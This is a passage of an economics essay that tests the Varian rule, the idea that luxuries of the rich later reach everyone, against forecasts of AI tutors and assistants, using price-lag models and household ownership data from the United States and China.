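# Do the Luxuries of the Rich Predict What Everyone Will Have? Testing the Varian Rule on AI Tutors, Assistants and Medical Teams

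## The rule, its origins and the forecasts about AI that rest on it

The Varian rule is the forecast that middle-income people will soon have an equivalent of what the rich have now, and that poor people will have it somewhat later. It is named after Hal Varian, who stated it in 2011 and again in 2013, when he was chief economist at Google. Varian based the rule on consumer technology such as televisions and mobile phones, which had gone from expensive novelties to ordinary possessions. He used it to predict that machines would soon do for most people what chauffeurs, maids and personal assistants do for the rich.

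Rich families hire private tutors, executives have assistants, and people with enough money can consult several specialist doctors at short notice. Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence to give everyone a version of each. How far to trust these forecasts depends on how well the rule has worked in the past, and on whether the services of a tutor or doctor can spread as television did.

### Two statements with different timetables

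Varian (2011) stated the rule in "Micromultinationals Will Run the World", a *Foreign Policy* article mostly about small companies that use cheap computing to operate globally. He wrote that industrial robots had long been so expensive that only large companies could afford them, but that information technology was lowering their price, which would make the services they perform cheaper. The rule comes immediately after this point, followed by examples that the encyclopedia entry *Varian Rule* preserves.

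Varian repeated the rule, with a different timetable, on September 10, 2013, in a talk to the National Association for Business Economics in San Francisco. The association's journal published the talk as *Beyond Big Data* (2014), and the technology writer John Naughton quoted the passage in full in a blog post, *Privacy is sooo… yesterday*.

| | *Foreign Policy*, 2011 | "Beyond Big Data", 2013 |
|---|---|---|
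| Middle-income people have it after | 10 years | 5 years |
| Poor people have it after | 20 years | 10 years |
| Past successes | Video recorders, flat-screen TVs, mobile phones | Radio, TV, dishwashers, mobile phones, flat-screen TVs |
| Forecasts | Self-driving cars in place of chauffeurs | Self-driving cars, housecleaning robots and digital assistants in place of chauffeurs, maids and personal assistants |

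Halving the lags changes when the forecasts can be checked. On the 2011 timetable, middle-income people should have had their equivalent by 2021 and poor people should have it by 2031. On the 2013 timetable, the dates are 2018 and 2023. Varian gave no reason for the change in the passage.

By 2013 Varian had also dropped two qualifications. In 2011 he promised "something equivalent" to what the rich have, and he expected cars to drive themselves "at least in some circumstances". In 2013 he said that the middle class would get "what rich people have now" and that everyone would have access to driverless cars in a few more years. The word "equivalent" was more necessary in the 2013 forecasts than in the older ones, since nobody was predicting that the middle class would employ maids. For personal assistants he named Google Now (his employer's product), Apple's Siri, a Microsoft assistant still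 in development and IBM's Watson. He added that these assistants would be so useful that worries about privacy would come to seem quaint.

The name "Varian Rule" came later. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who writes on technology and the economy, discussed the idea in the *Financial Times* in April 2015, and a letter to the paper a few days later credited him with coining the name. In the excerpt carried by the blog Afflictor, McAfee wrote, "This works." He reasoned that technical progress quickly makes expensive goods and services cheaper and so speeds their spread, and he said that a forecaster using the method would have foreseen Uber and the worldwide spread of smartphones.

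The Uber example supports the rule less than it seems to. Uber is presumably the cheap counterpart of having a driver, but when Varian reasoned from chauffeurs in 2011, he predicted robotic cars. Ride-hailing with human drivers fits the rule well in hindsight.

Others soon adapted the rule, sometimes changing its meaning. Within days, the economist Paul Krugman used it to explain the appeal of the Apple Watch, but the entry *Varian Rule* quotes him as writing about what affluent people will *want*. That is a forecast about demand, and people can want something for a long time without getting it. The critic Evgeny Morozov restated the rule with the lags of five and ten years, and objected to the terms on which the poor would get their luxuries. The letter-writer who credited McAfee proposed a gloomier corollary, that the middle class's growing exposure to what the poor go through today might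 also predict the future.

### Luxuries into necessities: Mises and Hayek

The idea behind the rule is more than a century old. The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde described how an innovation starts as an extravagance of the elite and ends as something everyone considers indispensable. Mises Daily's *Luxuries into Necessities*, a later printing of an essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, credits Tarde with the idea. Mises had already adopted it in his book *Liberalism* (1927), in a chapter that the Mises Institute has republished as *Understanding the Proper Meaning of “Equality”*. "Every advance first comes into being as the luxury of a few rich people", he wrote, and afterwards becomes a necessity for all. His examples were the fork, which scandalised medieval Venice when a Byzantine noblewoman ate with a golden one, the indoor bathroom, and the car, which in twenty years had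 gone from a luxury to something an American worker owned. Mises was defending inequality rather than forecasting. He argued that luxury spending gives industry the incentive to discover new things and makes other people aware of new wants.

Mises (1956), in *Luxuries into Necessities*, held that capitalism shortens the lag between a novelty's appearance and its general use to almost nothing, because large firms make their money from mass markets. The fork took centuries to come into general use, the car more than twenty years, and nylon stockings two or three. He thought television had gone through practically no period when only a small minority enjoyed it.

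This is awkward for Varian, who listed television among the successes of a rule under which the poor wait a decade. If Mises was right about the trend, the rule works only for goods that spread at a moderate pace, because a lag of centuries is too long to plan around and forecasters learn nothing from looking at the rich if everyone gets a good at the same time.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, described the mechanism more fully in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that new goods are at first too expensive for more than a few people. By making small quantities for the rich, producers gradually learn to make the same thing or something similar with far fewer resources, until they can supply the great majority. A large part of what the rich spend therefore serves to "defray the cost of the experimentation". The rich also find out which new ways of living are worth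 having, and so guide the development of goods that will reach the masses in "twenty or fifty years' time". Eventually, in his account, producers earn more by serving the many than the few, and the gap between those ahead and those behind narrows.

Varian's rule requires only that the rich have things first. Hayek made a stronger claim, that many improvements would never have reached everybody if some people had not enjoyed them long before. He was much more cautious about forecasting, and wrote that an understanding of the forces behind progress can never enable us to make "specific predictions". Varian, half a century later, did offer a timetable, but he said very little about the mechanism that Hayek had described.

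Hayek also made an exception for personal services, which bears directly on tutors, assistants and doctors. In the part of the book that the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted as *The Common Sense of Progress* (1960), he wrote that most gains of the few reach the rest in time, but that "with such amenities as personal services, it would be clearly impossible". Personal services consist mainly of another person's time, such as that of a maid, a chauffeur or a private tutor. Hayek did not explain why they are an exception, but one reason is arithmetic. A full-time servant uses up one person's working life, so if everyone had one, including the servants, society would need as many servants as people. Hayek even thought that progress deprives the wealthy of such services.

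The Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organisation, passed on an illustration that the economist Brad DeLong found in Agatha Christie's autobiography. Christie had never expected to be rich enough to own a car, or poor enough to have no servants. During her lifetime, cars became ordinary and live-in servants became rare.

The economic historian Gregory Clark turned the old idea into a forecast before Varian did. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), as quoted by the Mises Wire, he wrote that the lifestyle of the rich "predicts powerfully how we will all eventually live". Clark set no date and made his forecast conditional on continued economic growth. Varian added a number of years and confidently applied the rule to the services that Hayek had ruled out. His confidence rests on machines. If a robot can drive or clean, the service no longer takes up another person's time, and Hayek's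 arithmetic no longer applies. But the buyer then gets a machine where the rich had a person, so the forecast also needs evidence that the machine is as good.

### A personal team for everyone

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made one of the broadest AI forecasts of this kind. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he predicted that each of us would eventually have a personal team of virtual experts. Children would have virtual tutors able to teach any subject in any language at whatever pace the child needs, and he imagined similar ideas for health care, without saying what they were. The blog post *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age* (2024) quotes the passage and compares it with *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about an interactive book that an aristocrat commissions for his granddaughter and that a poor girl comes to own. Altman gave no year for the tutors. He said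 computing power must first become cheap and plentiful, a condition that Varian's rule does not include. Otherwise, he warned, AI "becomes mostly a tool for rich people".

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more willing to give a date. His November 2023 post, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, predicted that the change would come within five years. People would tell a device in ordinary language what they wanted done, and software with a rich understanding of their lives would do it. Gates called this software an agent and expected that anyone online would be able to have one as a personal assistant in the near future. He noted that, until then, only another person, such as a close friend or personal assistant, had been able to give such help. Fortune (2023) described the forecast in terms of a privilege, having one's own executive assistant, and put it less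 than a decade away.

The day after Gates's post, VentureBeat pointed out that he already had a stake in personal AI, which the post did not mention. Altman runs a company that sells AI, and Varian worked for the maker of the assistant he used as an example. Several well-known promises of personal staff for everyone therefore come from people who stand to gain if the public believes them. That doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but evidence from other sources should count for more.

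Gates's tone had darkened by August 2026, though he had expressed doubts before. Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*, reported Gates's view that AI could either reduce inequity or make it worse. In his August 2026 essay, Gates called it either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", and wrote that nobody had a plan for the transition. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, summarised the dangers he saw as permanent job losses, better-equipped criminals, and harm to children's development and to human relationships. Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026) reported his warning that the tool that lets people learn more than ever could also lead many to learn less. Gates cited a 2025 study that linked heavier AI use with less critical thinking, most strongly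 among younger people.

In *Guest essay*, an abbreviated version of the same essay, Gates predicted that farmers in poor countries would soon get better advice on weather, seeds, soil and disease than even the richest farmers get today. This forecast is bolder than Varian's, in which the poor get what the rich have now after a decade or two.

Gates also argued that comparisons with past innovations lead people to underestimate AI, because no earlier technology could spread so fast or substitute for human thought. But this argument weakens the optimists' case too, since a forecaster who sets aside the history of past innovations can no longer cite the radio and the dishwasher as evidence. Gates wanted society to keep some work "Human Reserved". He wrote that a robot could tell a patient that a disease is incurable but should not, so for that task, at least, he did not accept the machine as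 an equivalent.

Unlike McAfee, Krugman and Morozov, who discuss Varian's rule by name, Altman and Gates do not cite him in these passages. They share only the expectation that a privilege of the few will become available to all. They do not argue from the history of earlier luxuries, and they mostly leave out the stage in which the rich go first, since an assistant for anyone online reaches the rich and the middle class together. Their forecasts might still come true even if the rule failed for dishwashers. The rule is outside evidence for those forecasts, a reason to believe that what begins as a privilege usually spreads.

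### Four tests

Varian's sentence makes several claims, and a good can support one while contradicting another. It therefore helps to test reach, order, lag and equivalence separately.

Reach is whether a good gets to most people. The usual measure is penetration, the share of households or people who own or use the good. Varian did not say where "rich", "middle-income" and "poor" begin and end, or whether he meant the poor of the United States or of the world, so anyone who applies the test has to choose. The choice matters because a good can have 90 percent penetration in one country and 10 percent in another.

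Order refers to whether the rich had the good before everyone else. If all income groups take up a product at the same time, nobody could have predicted its spread by watching the rich, even if it is a great success.

Lag is the number of years between one income group's adoption of a good and another's. One way to measure it is to pick a level of ownership and compare the dates when each group reached it. If half of rich households owned an appliance in 1970 and half of poor households owned it in 1990, the lag at that level is twenty years. The lag at 10 percent might be quite different, which is one reason two accurate accounts of the same good can disagree.

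Equivalence, meaning whether the later version does what the original did, is the hardest of the four to judge. A cheap radio receives the same broadcast as an expensive one. A self-driving car replaces a chauffeur's driving, but it doesn't carry bags or run errands. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, in a reply to Krugman quoted in the entry *Varian Rule*, raised the subtler difference that the wealthy have power over their servants. A butler who knows his employer's secrets depends on the employer for his wages, but the owner of a digital assistant has no such hold over the company that runs it.

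Where the good is supposed to produce a result, such as learning or health, researchers can test equivalence directly with a randomised trial. Chance decides which participants get a tutor, so the two groups are alike on average, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the tutoring. Simply comparing users with non-users is not enough, because families who hire tutors tend to differ from other families in income and ambition.

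Researchers compare trials that used different exams by dividing each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The result is called the effect size. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 100 points and pupils tutored by AI end up 20 points ahead. The effect size is 0.2, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. If human tutors produced an effect of 0.4 in a comparable trial, the AI tutor would have produced half the gain of the human tutoring that the rich were buying.

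### Why a list of successes cannot test the rule

Varian, McAfee and Mises all supported the idea by naming things that were once luxuries and are now common. Such a list leaves out the luxuries that never spread. A forecaster needs a base rate, which is the share of all comparable cases, including failures, in which an outcome occurred. The numbers in the following example are invented. In an imaginary economy, someone kept track of 1,000 new goods and services.

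| | Became a mass good | Did not | Total | Share that became a mass good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich had it first | 90 | 810 | 900 | 10% |
| The rich had no head start | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A forecaster at the start would have faced 900 luxuries without knowing which 90 would become mass goods, and by predicting success for all of them would have been wrong 810 times. Someone looking back from the present sees 100 mass goods, 90 of which began as luxuries, and could wrongly conclude that luxuries usually spread. That 90 percent is the chance that a mass good was once a luxury, whereas a forecast needs the chance that a luxury will become a mass good, which is 10 percent. Even if Mises was right that every advance begins with the rich, it would not follow that everything the rich have is an advance that will reach everyone else.

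The last column of the table also shows that goods the rich had first did no better than the others in this economy, so watching the rich did not help with forecasting. If there had been 10,000 goods without a head start, and still only 10 of them had caught on, a luxury would have been a hundred times likelier to spread than another good. The rule would then be a useful way to draw up a list of candidates, even though nine in ten of them would still fail. Varian called it only a "simple" or "easy" way to forecast, and perhaps he meant only that it was useful in this way. The list of successes would be the same in both economies, so we cannot use it to tell which one we live in.

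A fair test has to start with a list of luxuries fixed before the outcome was known, and then follow up every item. Hayek's term "experimentation" implies that some of what the rich try will lead nowhere, and the test should count those cases too. Varian's chauffeurs, maids and personal assistants qualify as such a list because he named them in advance. But the list is very short, and he chose services that he could already foresee machines providing.

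## Economic theory: when falling prices carry a good from rich to poor

The simplest mechanism that could produce Varian's timetable is a falling price. A new good starts out expensive, gets cheaper every year, and reaches each income group when that group can afford it. A small model of this process shows how fast the price must fall for Varian's ten- and twenty-year predictions to hold, and why televisions and chauffeurs differ so much.

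### A formula for the lag

Suppose a household buys a good as soon as the price drops to a fixed share of its yearly income, say 5 percent. A household earning $400,000 a year buys when the price reaches $20,000, one earning $80,000 buys at $4,000, and one earning $20,000 buys at $1,000. If incomes don't change, the price has to fall by a factor of five between the rich household's purchase and the middle one's, and by another factor of four before the poor one buys. Rising incomes shorten the wait because they raise the amount each household will pay.

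Let the price fall at a rate d and let all incomes grow at a rate g, so that the ratio between any two incomes stays constant. (Both are continuous rates, like continuously compounded interest.) Write s for the share of income at which people buy. If the rich household buys at time zero, the price at that moment is s × Y_rich. After t years it is s × Y_rich × e^(−dt), while the most that a poorer household will pay has grown to s × Y_poor × e^(gt). The poorer household buys when the two are equal. The share s cancels, and taking logarithms gives

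lag = ln(Y_rich / Y_poor) / (d + g)

The starting price does not appear in the formula. It affects when the rich buy, but not how long everyone else waits after them.

| d + g | From $400,000 to $80,000 | From $80,000 to $20,000 | Whole way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 years | 28 years | 60 years |
| 0.15 | 11 years | 9 years | 20 years |
| 0.30 | 5.4 years | 4.6 years | 10 years |
| 2.3 (a tenfold fall every year) | 8 months | 7 months | 1.3 years |

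At a rate of 0.15, the price relative to income falls by about 14 percent a year, and the lags are close to those in Varian's 2011 version. His 2013 version halves the lags, which requires a rate of 0.30, or about 26 percent a year. At 0.05, the poor household waits sixty years. If the price falls tenfold every year, the lags are so short that watching the rich gives a forecaster almost no warning.

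The result also depends on who counts as poor. A household living on $2,000 a year would get the good about 35 years after the $400,000 household, even at 0.15.

All this assumes that the price keeps falling. If it never falls below $2,000, the household earning $20,000, which will pay only $1,000, has to wait for its income to double. At 2 percent growth, that takes another 35 years. Whether a good reaches most people therefore depends on how low its price can go, and a fast early drop doesn't guarantee that it will fall far enough.

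### What the formula leaves out

People don't buy a product as soon as they can afford it. Kaldasch (2013), in *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market*, also makes the number of possible buyers depend on price relative to average income, but he adds word of mouth. News of the product spreads among those who can already afford it, sales level off, and after that only falling prices bring in new buyers. If the news reaches poorer groups late, their lag will be longer than the formula gives.

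By contrast, a loan can let a poor household buy a good before it has saved the full price. Khan and Ravikumar (2000), in *Costly Technology Adoption and Capital Accumulation*, studied households that must pay a one-off cost to switch to a more productive technology, such as the high-yield seeds of the Green Revolution. If households cannot borrow, each one switches when its wealth passes a threshold, so richer households switch sooner. However, Khan and Ravikumar's results also held when they allowed some borrowing.

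Their model raises a more serious problem for the formula, which assumes that income ratios stay constant. In the model, the new technology makes its owners richer, so inequality grows while everyone else is still saving to buy it. Owning a television doesn't raise anyone's income, but a good tutor might raise a child's later earnings. Once the rich have bought the technology, the wait for everyone else depends on how fast their own incomes grow. If the price falls at 3 percent a year, a middle-income household whose income grows at 2 percent waits 32 years, but one whose income stagnates waits 54.

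Many goods are also useless without other goods or skills. In *Information Societies and Digital Divides*, Sorj (2008) points out that cars need paved roads, which nobody builds until there are enough cars, and that a telephone is of little use until other people own one. He also notes that people can use radio and television without being able to read, while computers require some schooling. An AI tutor needs electricity, a device and usually broadband. If a connection costs $600 a year, a family without one must pay that much to use even a free tutoring program.

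A falling price may even fail to attract buyers who could afford the good. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reviews research on American tractors. Their quality-adjusted price fell most steeply before 1920, when few farmers bought them. Tractors spread quickly only after farm wages began to rise in the mid-1930s, because they competed with teams of horses and the labourers who worked them. Stokey leaves out consumer goods, which she thinks spread for other reasons. But household machines that save work also compete with labour, in the form of somebody's time.

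The formula also assumes that everyone wants the good equally and will give up the same share of income for it. But a poor household has less left after rent and food. If it can spare only half the share that a rich household can, its lag at 0.15 grows by nearly five years. The formula further assumes that the good stays the same, whereas manufacturers often reach poorer customers by making a worse version. Those customers then get it sooner, but it may fail the test of equivalence.

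### Why a personal service breaks the model

The price of a personal service is mostly a wage, and wages tend to rise along with other incomes. A full-time assistant at $50,000 a year costs one eighth of the $400,000 household's income, five eighths of the $80,000 household's, and two and a half times the $20,000 household's. If every income doubles, including the assistant's, the assistant costs $100,000 and all three ratios stay the same. In the formula, a price that rises at the rate g has a d of −g, so d + g is zero and the lag is infinite. Hayek's exception for personal services therefore follows from prices as well as from headcounts.

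Economists call this problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who analysed it with William Bowen in the 1960s using the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long today as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to keep up roughly with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Even if assistants got 1 percent more done per hour each year, d + g would be only 0.01 and the middle-income household would still wait 160 years.

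For the same eighth of its income, the $80,000 household could hire an assistant one day a week, and many families do have a weekly cleaner or tutor. Servants are also easier to afford where incomes are very unequal, because their wages are low relative to their employers' incomes. But growth that raises all incomes at the same rate leaves that ratio unchanged, so it doesn't make a full-time assistant easier to afford.

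AI changes the forecast only where it replaces the person's time. If software does 80 percent of the assistant's work at negligible cost and a human does the rest, the price drops from $50,000 to $10,000. That is an eighth of the middle-income household's earnings, so that household buys. The poor household needs a price of $2,500, which requires software to replace 95 percent of the hours. The remaining hours are still paid at a human wage, so the price again stops falling relative to income. If a doctor must check every AI diagnosis, the doctor's time may limit the service even long after computing becomes almost free.

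The very rich seem to spend a lot on things of this kind. *The Innovation Engel Curve* (Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2026) used the transaction records of 604,499 American households from 2015 to 2019. It defined a luxury firm as one that made more than half its sales to the top 1 percent of spenders. The top 1 percent spent 30 percent of their money at such firms, while everyone else spent less than 1 percent. Luxury firms held fewer patents than other firms, with a count of 5.8 against 12.8.

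To explain the pattern, Carvalho and colleagues propose that rich people, once they have all the mass-market goods they can use, spend further income on exclusive goods, which artisans make by labour alone and sell at a markup on the wage. The labour-only production is assumed, and patents are an imperfect measure, since firms can find cheaper ways to make things without patenting them. If the explanation is roughly right, though, many of the top 1 percent's purchases will not become cheap through factory production, so forecasters may do better to watch people who are affluent but less rich.

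### When the rich pay for the first version

The formula takes the rate of price decline as given. Several economists have built models in which prices fall because the rich bought early, an idea close to Hayek's.

Matsuyama (2002), in *The Rise of Mass Consumption Societies*, described industries that take off one after another, like geese in flight. Producers become more efficient as they produce more, so sales to people who can already afford a good lower its price. The next group can then buy it, and their purchases lower the price again. Households also buy a wider range of goods over time, which starts the same process in other industries. The process continues only if incomes are neither too equal nor too unequal. If they are too equal, nobody buys the expensive early units and producers never become more efficient. If the next group is too much poorer than the rich, the price never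 falls far enough for them to buy. In this model, the poor need the middle class, because its purchases lower the price further after the rich have bought.

In *The Macroeconomics of Model T*, Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller (2013) replace learning by practice with deliberate research. Firms in their model can invent a new luxury for the rich or find a way to mass-produce a cheaper, worse version of an existing one for the poor. The title refers to the Ford Model T, which appeared in 1908, when 1 percent of American households had a car. By 1924 half of all households had one, and by 1927 Ford had made more than 15 million Model Ts, using assembly lines and interchangeable parts. The paper quotes the economist Jacob Schmookler, who observed that inventions of this sort reduce quality as well as cost, but reduce cost more.

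So the mass version starts out inferior. Foellmi and colleagues also worked out an extension in which quality keeps improving and the mass product can end up better than the original luxury. In that case, whether the two are equivalent depends on when they are compared. Cars roughly followed this pattern.

Two other results fit the Varian rule less well. When the income gap between rich and poor widens, the rich will pay more for novelties, and firms move their research from mass versions to new luxuries. Rich buyers can thus pay for the first version of a good while drawing research away from the mass version. A firm that already sells the luxury also has less reason than an outsider to make it cheaper, since the mass version would compete with its own product. When Foellmi and colleagues allowed outsiders to enter the market in their model, the outsiders did all the research on mass production.

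Their basic model also treats all goods alike, so it predicts what share of luxuries will have a mass version at any time, but not which ones. To predict the order in which luxuries reach the mass market, they had to add an assumption, such as a ranking of goods by how urgently people want them. A forecaster therefore needs to know more about a particular luxury than that the rich have it.

### Innovation for the people who can pay

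In these models, goods spread from richer to poorer buyers, but firms design many products for separate groups of customers. Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, argues that innovation can benefit one income group without reaching another, using the example that a better scotch doesn't help someone who buys tobacco instead. As high earners' incomes grow, demand for the products they buy rises. Firms respond by introducing new products for them, and the added competition holds down the prices of existing products.

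To test this, Jaravel used records from about 50,000 American households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2015, and sales data from more than 45,000 stores. He sorted the households into five income groups, the lowest earning under about $20,000 and the highest over about $100,000, and computed an inflation rate for each. For products on sale in consecutive years, prices rose by 1.87 percent a year for the bottom group and 1.21 percent for the top. This gap of 0.66 percentage points adds up to about 7 percent over eleven years. The annual gap grew to 0.88 points when he counted the benefit of new products, on which the top group spent a larger share of its money. In coarser data covering all household spending, the gap was about 0.37 points.

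Jaravel used population changes to test whether growing demand itself slows inflation, since the rich might just prefer products whose prices would have risen slowly anyway. Groups that differ in age, region and other traits buy different things, so when one group grows, demand for its favourite products rises for reasons largely unrelated to their prices. He found that when demand grew one percentage point faster, inflation on existing products fell by 0.42 percentage points. He calculated that this effect explains more than half of the inflation gap between rich and poor.

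The study gives strong evidence, but mostly about food, drink, toiletries and household supplies, which account for between 7 and 13 percent of household spending. Innovation in these categories usually means a new variety of an existing product, such as another kind of yogurt, so the study does not test whether a new type of product, such as the dishwasher, spreads.

Jaravel's finding is also less damaging to the rule than it looks. When prices rise more slowly for the things the rich buy, luxuries can come within reach of everyone else. Organic spinach, one of Jaravel's own examples, cost 60 percent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7 percent more in 2015. *Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield 2023) models an economy in which every good follows this path. Measured inflation in the model is permanently higher for the poor, yet their welfare improves as fast as that of the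 rich. This is possible because an inflation index counts price cuts only on what a household is buying at the time, so it misses those that came while only richer people were buying the good. But Oberfield assumes that the poor will eventually buy what the rich buy now, which is the point in dispute, so his model shows only that Jaravel's numbers are compatible with the rule.

*Transforming Luxuries into Necessities* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using the same household panel to follow categories such as yogurt and shampoo. Over the twelve years after a firm began selling in a category, prices fell by about 21 percent after inflation, or about 2 percent a year, and the average buyer's place in the income ranking dropped by about four percentiles. Goods did move from richer to poorer customers, but slowly. At that rate, if real incomes grow by 1 percent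 a year, the formula puts the middle-income household 54 years behind the rich one, and the poor household another 47 years behind that.

Shampoo was never expensive enough to make many people wait half a century for it, but a costly good whose price fell at the same pace could be. In the model that Du and colleagues fitted to their data, about half of the price decline came from established firms' research and half from new competitors, so the wait should be longer where new competitors cannot enter the market.

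## Ownership records: how fast goods spread between income groups and countries

Varian's lags are claims about dates, so the most direct test is a record of who owned each good in each year, ideally with separate shares for rich, middle-income and poor households. A national average is not enough because it doesn't show how ownership varied with income. Half of American households had a car by 1924, but the average would have been the same if half of every income group had owned one, or if all of the richer half had owned one and none of the poorer half had.

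### American households from 1992 to 2002

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Supplemental Measures of Material Well-Being* (2005) divides households into ten equal groups by yearly spending and gives the share of each group that owned various appliances and vehicles in 1992 and 2002. Spending is not the same as income, but it is a reasonable guide to who is well off, because people tend to save in good years and borrow in bad ones.

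The table compares the top tenth of spenders with the fifth tenth (just below the middle) and the bottom tenth. The last two columns show how long after the top tenth each of the other groups reached 50 percent ownership, assuming ownership rose in a straight line between the two years.

| Percent owning, 1992 → 2002 | Top tenth | Fifth tenth | Bottom tenth | Lag of fifth tenth | Lag of bottom tenth |
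|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 46 → 91 | 14 → 55 | 4 → 21 | about 8 years | over 9 years |
| Dishwasher | 88 → 88 | 44 → 55 | 12 → 24 | over 5 years | over 10 years |
| Video recorder | 94 → 98 | 72 → 89 | 22 → 56 | unknown | 8 to 25 years |
| Microwave | 94 → 98 | 78 → 95 | 39 → 77 | unknown | 3 to 24 years |
| Clothes dryer | 93 → 95 | 66 → 77 | 30 → 47 | unknown | over 10 years |
| Car, truck or van | 96 → 95 | 91 → 91 | 46 → 48 | unknown | over 10 years |
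| Colour television | 99 → 100 | 96 → 99 | 78 → 92 | unknown | unknown |
| Refrigerator | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 95 → 95 | unknown | unknown |

If the top tenth passed 50 percent ownership before 1992, the figures give only a minimum lag. The lag also has a maximum for video recorders, which came on sale in the late 1970s, and for microwaves, which fewer than 1 percent of households had in 1971.

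Computers fit the rule best. Ownership reached 50 percent in the top tenth by income around 1993 and in the fifth tenth around 2001. That lag of about eight years falls between the five years Varian gave in 2013 and the ten he gave in 2011. With five-year lags, the bottom tenth should have reached 50 percent by about 2003, but it was at 21 percent in 2002, so it very probably missed that date. With ten-year lags, the date would be 2013, after these figures end.

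The video recorder, from Varian's 2011 list, is compatible with either timetable. The dishwasher, which he added in 2013, probably spread too slowly for both. Ownership in the bottom tenth rose by only 12 percentage points in ten years, and at that pace would not have reached half until about 2023, more than thirty years after the top tenth. This is a rough extrapolation, and the figures include machines that landlords provide, so a household without a dishwasher may be renting a flat that doesn't have one. But novelty is unlikely to explain the slow spread, since video recorders and microwaves are newer and spread much faster.

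Cars are an even stranger case. Ownership in the country as a whole reached 50 percent in 1924, but in the bottom tenth it was still just short of that in 2002, a lag of at least 78 years. Some of these people may not have wanted a car. A student in a college room, for example, counts as a separate household in this survey, and probably one with low spending. In the next tenth up, 73 percent had a vehicle, so cars did reach most people of modest means, but the lag for the bottom tenth is far longer than any Varian predicted.

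In 1992 the top tenth was ahead of the bottom tenth in every row of the table, and for computers each tenth owned more than the one below it. This supports the rule's claim that richer households get goods first. But the top tenth also led in food freezers, which 42 percent of it owned in 1992, compared with 21 percent of the bottom tenth. Ten years later the share had fallen to 38 percent at the top and barely changed at the bottom. The Bureau suggests that tastes may have changed. A forecaster who expected freezers to spread from well-off households to everyone else would have been wrong.

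A second set of figures compares households below the poverty line with all households in 1992 and 1998. Among poor households, ownership of air conditioners rose from 53 to 68 percent, almost exactly the share for all households in 1992. Ownership of computers rose from 7 to 18 percent, a little short of the 21 percent for all households in 1992. So for these two goods, the poor were six years or slightly more behind the average household, and further behind the rich by an unknown amount. They were much further behind on dishwashers, which 26 percent of poor households owned in 1998, compared with 49 percent of all households in 1992. Even the telephone, which dates from 1876, had not reached every home, and 19 percent of poor households had none in 1992 and 13 percent had none in 1998.

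The survey behind the poverty figures has included questions on appliances and telephones only since 1992, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Extended Measures of Well-Being*. By then 99 percent of households had a refrigerator, 97 percent a television and 95 percent a telephone, so the figures cover only the end of their spread. Neither set of figures covers mobile phones or home internet. These records confirm that nearly everyone eventually got most of the goods that Varian, McAfee and Mises cited, but not how long the poor waited for them.

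### Income thresholds in China

Appliances spread much later in China, and within a single generation, so a household survey could follow more of the process. In *Household appliance ownership and income inequality*, Li, Fei and colleagues used a survey that followed Chinese households over nine rounds between 1989 and 2011. Averaging the answers within each community, usually a village or urban neighbourhood, gave them 1,920 observations of how many households owned a television, refrigerator, washing machine or air conditioner.

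Ownership of such goods tends to follow an S-shaped curve as income rises. Almost nobody buys the appliance below a certain income threshold, then ownership climbs steeply and levels off once nearly everyone has one. To estimate the threshold, Li and colleagues tried 99 income levels for each appliance. For each level, they calculated the share of a community's households below it and tested how strongly that share predicted ownership. They chose the level with the strongest effect. It was between 8,500 and 9,000 yuan of yearly household income for the television, refrigerator and washing machine, and over 60,000 yuan for the air conditioner, all in 2011 prices.

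The average community's income grew by about 6 percent a year over the period. At that rate, a household that could just afford a television would need 32 years to reach the air-conditioner threshold if the threshold stayed the same. The threshold probably changed, since the number of air conditioners per hundred households rose from 30 in 2006 to 86 in 2011. Some of these were second or third units in richer homes, but falling prices may also have lowered the threshold. The estimated threshold is also uncertain because it lies near the 95th percentile of incomes, where the survey had few households. The fixed threshold is therefore a poor guide to the lag for air conditioners, but the gap between the two thresholds shows why the same family might get one appliance decades before another.

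Inequality generally reduced ownership. Two communities with the same average income can differ widely in how many households earn enough to buy a refrigerator, and in the more unequal one, some of the money belongs to people who already have one. But inequality can raise ownership at the very start, when average income is far below the level at which people buy an appliance. Li and colleagues give the example of ten households with 5,000 yuan each and an appliance that people buy only once they earn 40,000. None of them would buy it, but if a single household had all 50,000 yuan, that household would. They found signs of this for air conditioners, where more inequality among the poorer households went with slightly higher ownership.

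In their simulations, raising the poorest households to China's official poverty line barely changed ownership of washing machines, because the line, 2,300 yuan in 2011, was so far below the threshold. Whether growth favoured the rich or the poor also made little difference, because incomes were growing fast enough to carry most people past the threshold either way. They expect the distribution of growth to matter more where growth is slow. The link between inequality and ownership shrank when they controlled for differences between town and country.

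Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *The Role of Inequality in Technology Diffusion* (Lenzin, 2014), a master's thesis, analysed eight technologies in 72 countries, with only 186 observations. Countries where the middle class had a larger share of income tended to get a technology later but use it more in the long run. This is consistent with rich buyers bringing a good into a country and middle-income buyers spreading it.

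### Arrival and use in different countries

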